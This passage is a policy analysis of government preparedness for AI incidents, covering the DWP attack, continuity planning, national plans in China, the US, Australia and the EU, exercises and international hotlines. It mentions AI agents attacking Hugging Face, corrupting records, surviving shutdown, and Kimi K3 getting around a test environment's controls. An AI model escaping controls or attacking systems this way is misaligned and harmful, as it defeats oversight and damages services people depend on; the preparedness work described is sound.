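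The context makes the inference more plausible. According to LBC, Burnham said that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The centre has described attackers who connect AI models to conventional hacking tools, so that the model plans the steps of an attack and adapts when one fails. But it said that these attacks exploited familiar weaknesses, and that AI had mainly made them faster, more persistent and cheaper.

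By early December the government had not said which AI tools were used, who was responsible or how they got in. Jacqui Smith, a minister, declined to rule out involvement by a hostile state, according to LBC's *Government minister refuses to rule out state involvement in DWP cyberattack*. ThreatRoundup's *UK Prime Minister Says the DWP Hack Was AI-Enabled* (2026), which summarises another outlet's reporting, notes that nobody has said whether AI helped human attackers or carried out the intrusion itself. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had found no evidence that it had lost customers' data, but was still investigating whether anyone had accessed or removed information. On 3 December it told parliament that it had not estimated the cost, according to UK Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). An expert-led review may fill some of these gaps.

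### Advice to households

On 2 December Narayan told BBC radio that he had two bank accounts and that other people might consider doing the same, "to add a bit of resilience". He also recommended updating software quickly and using two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login (LBC's *AI minister suggests precaution people can take amid threat of cyber attacks*). Nikhil Rathi, the head of the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, had raised the idea of a second account in October.

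Downing Street called it Narayan's personal view. Heidi Alexander, the transport secretary, said it "isn't official government advice", according to LBC's *'It isn't official government advice'*. The official campaign, "Be Ready", covers emergencies in general, including cyberattacks and extreme weather. It suggests keeping some cash at home in case electronic payments or cash machines fail, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *Великобритания призовава хората да държат парите си в две различни банки*, which cites the BBC.

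Critics of the advice to open a second bank account pointed out that many people struggle to keep money in one. People who use overdrafts could also end up paying charges on both accounts. Neena Sharma, a specialist at the security company Filigran, mocked the contrast between the trillions invested in AI and advice to keep "contingency money in a second bank account" (ITPro's *Open second bank account to protect against cyber attacks, AI minister says*).

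A second bank account, like any backup, can also fail if it relies on the same systems as the first. Lloyds and Halifax belong to one banking group, and related brands may share technology, according to IBTimes UK's *UK AI Minister Says Britons Should Have Second Bank Account*. Even separate companies can share a cloud provider, as the October outage showed. A second account is more useful if it is with an unrelated bank, uses a different card network and has some money in it. A small amount of cash is better still for a short outage because it doesn't need a network.

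A Kroo Bank survey of people aged 25 to 64 found that 47% had more than one bank account, ITPro reports. That age range excludes most pensioners. A government can't assume that the people who depend most on its payments have another way to receive them, so it needs a plan to keep the payments going in addition to any advice it gives households.

### Is continuity the best first investment?

The DWP attack supports the argument that continuity measures help whatever the cause of a disruption. The department switched off its services on a Thursday, four days before anyone in government publicly mentioned AI, and kept paying people. It would have needed the same buffer and helplines after a faulty update or a fire.

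Gruetzemacher adds that leaders are more likely to order a drastic shutdown if they know society can cope with it. In the hospital example, suppose better paper systems halved the number of patients turned away each day. The alert would still need a one-in-eight chance of being true to justify a halt, because the improvement reduces the harm from both waiting and halting. But a mistaken halt would turn away 1,000 patients instead of 2,000, a risk a minister could more easily accept at night.

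Gruetzemacher also calls such measures politically tractable, since they don't require companies to slow down AI development. Contact lists and stored payment files are politically tractable, but keeping 500 spare caseworkers is less so. Regular practice without AI has another benefit in his framework, because he counts losing skills through dependence on AI as one route to an accidental loss of control.

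Continuity measures would do little against several kinds of incident. They can't retrieve a stolen model or stop an outbreak caused by an engineered pathogen. If attackers copied people's records, paying benefits on time wouldn't make the records private again. A backup service wouldn't stop AI agents that were still attacking other organisations.

Corrupted records are particularly difficult because the backup may be corrupted too. Suppose AI agents in the invented benefits service altered records for ten working days before anyone noticed. The stored payment file might then contain false accounts, and reusing it would pay them again. If the last clean copy was ten working days old, staff would have to redo 180,000 cases, which would take 90 working days at the normal spare capacity of 2,000 a day. The service would need several older copies that the agents couldn't change, and a quick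 way to check which one was clean.

If an adversarial AI system survived a shutdown, continuity measures would only give the government more time to respond. For incidents that spread, the ability to detect and halt them may prevent more harm than the ability to run services manually for another week.

Continuity work is therefore a good first investment against lost services, the most likely kind of damage, but only the cheaper parts clearly deserve to come first. For the benefits service, those are listing which suppliers share a model or cloud provider, protecting old copies of its records, agreeing a repeat-payment procedure with its bank and practising a day of working on paper. Before paying for hundreds of reserve staff, the government should compare their cost with that of a round-the-clock watch desk and a tested way to halt a model.

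## National plans for AI incidents and the exercises that test them

In an emergency, officials need a written plan to know who may call up reserve staff, use emergency powers or order the switch to backup systems. China, the United States, Australia and the European Union have all published texts that deal with AI incidents, but commentators sometimes overstate how firm these texts are.

### China

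In February 2025 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a new National Emergency Response Plan, which covers all kinds of emergencies and replaces arrangements from 2005. Two Australian policy advocates have since called China the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis. In The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026), they write that the plan listed AI security as a potential national disaster, alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks.

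AI security appears only once in the official text, on a list of subjects for officials to monitor that also includes the weather, plant pests, unusual financial activity and the movement of people. A separate passage sorts emergencies into natural disasters, accidents, public health emergencies and threats to public security. It counts cybersecurity and data incidents as accidents but doesn't mention AI. Chinese officials therefore have to watch for problems with AI, but the plan gives them no specific instructions for dealing with them.

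Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, describe the list more accurately, but they take it as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophes. The list also includes plant pests, so it is weak evidence of that. China's non-binding AI safety frameworks are better evidence. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, the 2024 framework described a future AI that acquires resources, copies itself and seeks power. The 2025 edition added a sudden leap in the system's intelligence. China therefore has an official loss-of-control scenario, but the emergency plan does not include it.

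An AI incident could still come under the plan if it resembled an emergency the plan already covers. The Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet, coordinates the response to cyber and data incidents, so it would probably take charge if AI agents changed access rights in hospitals. The National Health Commission handles disease outbreaks, probably including any caused by an AI-designed pathogen.

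Some of the plan's general rules would suit AI incidents. Officials must immediately report any event that might become a major emergency, even if it doesn't yet meet the severity standards. They must also decisively raise the level of response for improbable but extreme events. Such rules would help a British official trying to persuade the Prime Minister's Office at night that an AI warning deserved a COBR meeting.

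The plan also provides for warnings before an accident happens. After issuing one, officials can suspend work, production and transport where the law allows, and they can requisition property during the emergency. Each level of government pays for its own preparations. The departments that lead on each type of emergency must hold regular exercises, and officials who neglect this can face penalties.

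China's most detailed text on AI incidents is a guide for companies that run generative AI services, such as chatbots, and for the departments that handle their security incidents. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, adopted the guide on 15 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security* (2025). The committee had allowed 13 days for comments on a draft in December 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on TC260 guide on generated artificial intelligence service security emergency* (2024).

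The guide has ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. The level depends partly on how important the affected services and data are and how serious the business losses are, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). The response has four phases:

| Phase | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Preparedness | Writes procedures for each category and level of incident, sets up a response team, trains staff and holds drills |
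| Monitoring and early warning | Analyses data from the service and sets automatic alerts |
| Response | Assesses the incident, activates the plan, investigates, restores the service and tests it |
| Review and improvement | Evaluates what happened, runs simulations and records the lessons |

Companies should immediately report incidents at level 3 or above. If the guide numbers its levels as the national plan does, with level 1 the most severe, this covers all but the mildest incidents.

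An engineer on duty could follow a guide like this, but some of its methods suit chatbots better than agents. For example, it recommends that companies maintain keyword libraries, which may catch forbidden text but wouldn't stop an agent from breaking into another company's systems. Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese rules mainly address harmful content and security problems, and describe emergency preparedness for AI catastrophes as underdeveloped. They want China to require developers to decide in advance which dangerous abilities would lead them to add safeguards or withhold a model. They compare this to building codes that require fire resistance rather than to fire escapes, so their proposal would do more to prevent an emergency than to manage one.

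A milder case in early 2026 shows how Chinese regulators respond. Technology companies and local governments had quickly adopted OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. The national computer emergency team warned that the agent might misunderstand instructions and delete emails or important business data. Central regulators then restricted its use at state-owned companies and government agencies. They did this by giving orders to the organisations that used the agent, without a special AI plan.

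In May 2026 three Chinese agencies issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents. It requires developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Officials have also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents.

### The United States

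The AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave NIST the main task in preparing for AI incidents. Raunak and Cihon quote the plan as directing NIST to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries to add AI to the standards, procedures and equipment of incident-response teams. The equipment includes "fly-away kits", the portable tools that responders take to an incident.

Ten months later NIST was still defining the problem. Raunak and Cihon's presentation, subtitled "Sketching the Problem Space", proposed two initial projects, one to update existing cybersecurity guidance to cover attacks on AI and one to recommend how to respond to misuse and malfunctions. The ten key practices followed in October, but they are voluntary and mainly concern what companies should do.

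CNAS had already judged American readiness insufficient in November 2025. It called the Action Plan an ambitious foundation but a high-level blueprint that left open how agencies would carry it out and under what authority. It also expected companies to become less willing to share information voluntarily as the disadvantages of doing so grew. It recommended that agencies update CISA's response procedures with help from AI companies, practise regularly with those companies and review each incident afterwards. It also wanted contingency plans for particular AI scenarios, so that policy could change quickly. These are basic parts of preparedness, so the need to recommend them suggests that much was missing.

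CNAS supports the rapid development of AI, and its argument for preparedness is partly economic. It points out that the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl held back nuclear power for decades, and warns that a badly handled AI disaster could do the same to AI. This argument may persuade officials who see emergency planning as an obstacle to growth.

In June 2026, President Trump signed an order on frontier AI innovation and security, along with a memorandum on AI in national security, according to a monthly digest by the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* describes a September accord in which Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies promised the White House that they would police their own AI development. The accord may make an incident less likely, but it doesn't cover what a federal department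 should do when hospitals lose their systems.

The United States does have a plan for cyber emergencies, the National Cyber Incident Response Plan, published in 2016. CISA released a draft update in December 2024 and accepted public comments until 14 February 2025. In late 2026, Matthews still called the update a draft in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, an article Newsweek produced with an AI assistant. The article seems to imply, but doesn't state, that the update lacks final approval. If so, the 2016 plan remains the approved one.

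The draft's severity scale runs from 0 to 5. The top level, "black", is for an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, the stability of the government or American lives. The payments and hospital example could reach that level during the six hours of warning, because the threat only has to be imminent.

The plan's division of work fits an AI incident less well. Under the draft, a temporary coordination group would run the federal response, the FBI would investigate and counter the threat, CISA would give victims technical help, and intelligence officials would analyse the threat. If a faulty model caused the incident rather than a hacker, somebody would also have to persuade or order the company to halt the model, a task that doesn't clearly belong to any of these groups.

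### Australia

The Australian government said in its National AI Plan of December 2025 that it was preparing for "any potential AI-related incident". It intends to use its existing Crisis Management Framework and is evaluating how harm from AI fits into it. Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler, who wrote the article about China, want the government to make AI a separate category in the framework and write a dedicated crisis plan. Both work for Good Ancestors, a charity that campaigns on large risks to Australia, according to Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*.

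The Australian framework assigns a leader to each hazard, and the hazard closest to AI is a cyber incident. The cybersecurity minister leads the response to cyber incidents, and the Department of Home Affairs coordinates it. Grundy and Sadler argue that this would put the wrong people in charge of some AI emergencies. For example, an AI system could teach somebody to make a biological weapon without anyone breaking into a computer.

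They want the plan to list who can authorise each possible response, such as restricting access to a model or returning to an earlier version, and the harm each response might do to services that rely on the model. They also want officials to meet AI companies, data centre operators and safety experts before a crisis. The law on critical infrastructure doesn't treat the computing behind advanced AI as a distinct source of risk. They propose reviewing the law so that the government's emergency assistance arrangements clearly apply to the companies that provide this computing.

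The breach of the Medicare portal in June 2026, four months after they published their article, partly supports their argument. Services Australia reported it to the national cyber security centre, but Australia's AI safety institute didn't hear about it until four days later. Still, Services Australia was right to treat the breach as a cyber incident, because an outsider had entered a government system. A separate AI plan would have helped someone find OpenAI's email sooner only if it had included a staffed contact point.

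Most of what they want could go into an annex rather than a separate plan. The annex would have to belong to the general crisis framework, because health officials dealing with an AI-assisted biological attack might never look at an annex to the cyber plan.

### The European Union

The EU has arrangements for crises and rules for AI models, but the two are largely separate. A member state overwhelmed by a disaster can ask the others for help through a 24-hour emergency centre in Brussels. If the crisis needs political decisions, the Council of national ministers can activate its Integrated Political Crisis Response. A network of national cyber agencies coordinates the response to large cyber incidents, and the EU has a reserve of private companies that can help. Some of these arrangements could help hospitals whether or not AI caused their problems.

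The AI Act also lets the European Commission require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and fine a developer that refuses. But the Commission's AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and the procedure seems better suited to a dangerous product than to an emergency in which officials have an hour to decide.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models could also help planners. Companies that follow it must pay special attention to four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; sophisticated cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Zhang and colleagues explain that these companies must define risk tiers based on what their models can do, including at least one that no current model has reached. They must also estimate when their models might pass the highest tier. Planners could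 use those dates to decide when their assumptions about AI should expire.

### Comparing the plans

The table compares what these governments have published, counting arrangements for other emergencies as "partly" where they could cover some AI incidents.

| Question | China | United States | Australia | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a named AI scenario? | Partly: loss of control, but in the safety frameworks | No | No | Partly: four types of risk in the code for companies |
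| Has someone with authority approved a plan? | Partly: the Central Committee and State Council, for emergencies in general | Partly: the 2016 cyber plan | Partly: the general crisis framework | Partly: general crisis arrangements |
| Is there a lead body? | Partly: depends on the type of emergency | Partly: roles divided for cyber incidents | Partly: cybersecurity minister, for cyber incidents | Partly: AI Office for models, member states for the response |
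| Is there a trigger for a government response? | Partly: general levels of severity | Partly: cyber severity scale | Partly: for cyber incidents | Partly: for general crises and cyber incidents |
| Are there powers to act? | Partly: suspending work, requisitioning property | Partly: laws written for other purposes | Partly: critical infrastructure law | Partly: restricting or recalling a model |
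| Is there money for AI emergencies? | Partly: general emergency budgets | No specific sum | No specific sum | Partly: the cyber reserve |
| Has the government held an AI exercise? | None public, though the plan requires exercises | Yes, in 2024 | None public | None public |

Based on these answers, China has an approved all-hazards plan that mentions AI and a practical guide for AI companies. The US has a cyber plan that would cover some AI incidents, while Australia has promised to fit AI into a general framework. The EU has the clearest power over a model but no public plan for using that power in an emergency. None of these is an approved plan specifically for AI incidents that sets out assumptions, duties and resources.

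A government may also have plans that it hasn't published, but Australia probably had no finished plan for AI incidents when it issued its National AI Plan, because it was still evaluating where AI fitted into its framework. NIST's presentation in May 2026 suggests that American civilian agencies had no agreed procedures then, although the military or intelligence agencies may have had their own. Britain also seems to have had no agreed procedures in October 2026, when it announced that officials were looking at how to respond to incidents involving agents.

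China and the EU seem to have no public plan for AI incidents, but they may have unpublished ones. China's general plan leaves the exact conditions for starting a national response to more specific plans, and one for AI could exist without being public. In the EU, the member states would carry out much of the response, and some of them may keep their plans secret.

### What a tabletop exercise can show

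In a tabletop exercise, participants sit together while a facilitator describes an unfolding incident. They explain what they would do, whom they would call and what authority they would act under, but they don't switch anything off. These exercises are cheap and good at revealing confusion about roles.

The payments and hospital example, in which officials have one hour to decide whether to halt the model, would make a useful tabletop exercise. If the alert must pass through four people in turn and each needs 20 minutes to understand it, the decision takes 80 minutes, which is 20 minutes too long. Participants would notice this during the exercise and could fix it by alerting all four at once.

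The exercise would also be misleading because all four people are already in the room. At night, each might have an 80% chance of answering the phone quickly, so the chance that all four answer would be only 41%. If each had a deputy who was equally likely to answer, the chance of reaching someone for every role would rise to 85%. Officials can test how reachable people are by calling them one night without warning.

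A tabletop exercise also can't show whether the AI company can halt its model within two hours, because an employee may sincerely say that it can and be mistaken. To check, the company would have to time the shutdown of a test version that runs on as many machines as the real one.

The starting point also affects what participants learn. Exercise Cygnus began too late for them to practise stopping the virus. An AI exercise that began after the company had confirmed the incident would similarly leave out the hardest decision, which is how much disruption to accept because of an alert that may be false.

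### The exercises that governments and companies have held

On 13 June 2024 CISA held what it described as the federal government's first tabletop exercise on AI security incidents. More than 50 specialists from government agencies and companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, spent four hours on an imaginary cybersecurity incident involving an AI system. They practised sharing information and coordinating their responses. CISA held a second exercise that September, with a scenario set in the financial sector.

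CISA used the exercises to write a playbook, which it published in January 2025. The playbook explains what companies can voluntarily tell the government about an AI security incident and how CISA will use the information. Later guidance by Raunak and Cihon, from May 2026, used the playbook's definition of such an incident. This is a better record than that of Britain's Exercise Alice, after which the health department never assigned the agreed actions to anyone.

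But the playbook is mainly about attacks on AI systems. It would apply to the theft of a model, but it is much less suited to a developer losing control of its own agents. CISA's workforce has also shrunk since then, so some of the exercise participants may have left.

Governments have published less about any later exercises on AI. Official documents more often recommend that others hold them. The Chinese guide and the American practices of October 2026 both recommend drills for AI companies. CNAS wants the US government to hold regular exercises with companies and nonprofit organisations, which would at least let the people who have to work together meet.

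AI companies also run their own exercises. In October 2026 Axios reported that the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies were privately working through scenarios in which a rogue AI disrupts banks, telecommunications, power or water. According to Tom's Hardware, an OpenAI spokesperson said its teams discuss a range of scenarios but the company doesn't treat them as inevitable.

In this planning, the companies consider how to educate Congress after a major incident, since they expect lawmakers to try to slow or stop AI development. A company can reasonably prepare for that, but its priorities in an emergency will differ from a government's. A company might want to keep a profitable model running while officials want it halted, and only a joint exercise would reveal that disagreement beforehand.

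Companies already have emergency procedures that a joint exercise could test. In slides published by NIST, Google describes a central team that collects information about a critical incident, updates a shared document, alerts executives and organises the tactical response. Google also lists AI agents taking the wrong action as an emerging risk. Officials could check whether this team knows which government office to call and whether that office would know how to respond.

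### Channels between governments

A government may need another country's help to stop an AI system if the company or machines running it are there. The Australian government could repair its Medicare portal after the June breach, but only OpenAI could examine what the agent had done on its side. In a faster incident, Australian officials might have needed the US government to contact OpenAI for them.

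Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, recommends private emergency channels between decision-makers, like the hotline Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. Such a channel can help a government explain quickly that it didn't order an attack. CNAS also wants the US to discuss emergency response with other countries, including adversaries.

In September 2026, after President Trump met President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a communication channel with China for AI incidents, according to Axios. Both governments have good reason to want a way to clear up misunderstandings. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese port's computers, Beijing might mistake this for a deliberate attack, especially since China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, had written that month that advanced American models could pose serious risks to China's infrastructure.

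But a government can use a hotline to pass on only what it knows. OpenAI didn't identify its own agents as the likely attackers of Hugging Face until a week after the attack had ended. If China had asked about a similar attack during that week, American officials could have truthfully said they knew nothing about it, but that wouldn't have helped. A government that had ordered an attack would also deny it, so a denial would be more convincing if the company stopped the agents at once and shared records of what they had done. The hotline therefore depends on good reporting between companies and their own governments.

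Calling the developer's country is also less useful when the model is open-weight. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the controls of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times. If a copy of such a model escaped onto British machines, China could provide information about the model but couldn't switch the copy off, so Britain would have to disconnect it.

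Unofficial talks can make it easier for governments to set up a channel. In February 2026, researchers from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy met in Munich with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation. A main subject was the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminal groups. Governments may find this easier to discuss than each other's weapons, because neither side wants such groups to succeed.

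A report from the World Internet Conference, which is close to China's internet regulator, proposes international emergency protocols for suspending risky experiments and halting the release of models. According to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #24*, the report could influence the regulator, although official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI.

### Agreements drafted in advance

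Chatham House argues that governments should draft agreements now and activate them when a crisis makes cooperation politically possible. Its example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which committed countries to reducing their use of hydrofluorocarbons, a group of greenhouse gases. The US had led the drafting of an amendment years before enough countries were ready to accept it, so countries could agree relatively quickly once the politics changed.

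An agreement of this kind needs a fixed core that sets out its wording and main obligations. Because governments can't predict the exact crisis, it also needs separate parts that they can combine to suit the one that occurs. One part might cover AI-assisted biological weapons and another AI systems in the armed forces. Governments should also be ready to use existing bodies to monitor and enforce the agreement. They could negotiate calmly before a crisis and leave the hardest questions, such as enforcement and limits on national sovereignty, until they are ready to bring it into force.

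The delay makes negotiation easier but weakens the agreement. Enforcement and sovereignty are likely to be the main points of dispute, and a crisis is a bad time to settle them. Britain and the US, for example, could agree on forms and telephone numbers in advance and still have to argue during the emergency about whether one could ask the other to halt a company's model. Chatham House concedes that whether any draft is used would depend on political will at the time.

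The Kigali example suggests that a ready draft can speed up new rules after an AI crisis, but it offers little evidence about decisions that officials must make within hours. Hydrofluorocarbons warm the climate over many years, so governments could wait for political support without losing control of events.

Chatham House's more practical proposals don't require a treaty. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its existing crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI. Allied countries could form joint teams of technical experts through the international network of AI safety institutes, whose members already test models together. Governments could also agree on "red lines", such as the use of AI to design a biological weapon, and be required to share information whenever one is crossed.

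Cooperation would be easiest to begin among small groups of allies, since many already share intelligence, but these groups would leave out China, which produces some of the most widely used open-weight models. Chatham House accepts that large international forums are too slow for an emergency and thinks binding global rules on autonomous systems are decades away at best. A sensible first agreement could therefore cover only information sharing. Each government would name an office that answers at any hour and promise to pass on warnings about agents that have crossed a border. The governments could test this arrangement with one unannounced call a month.
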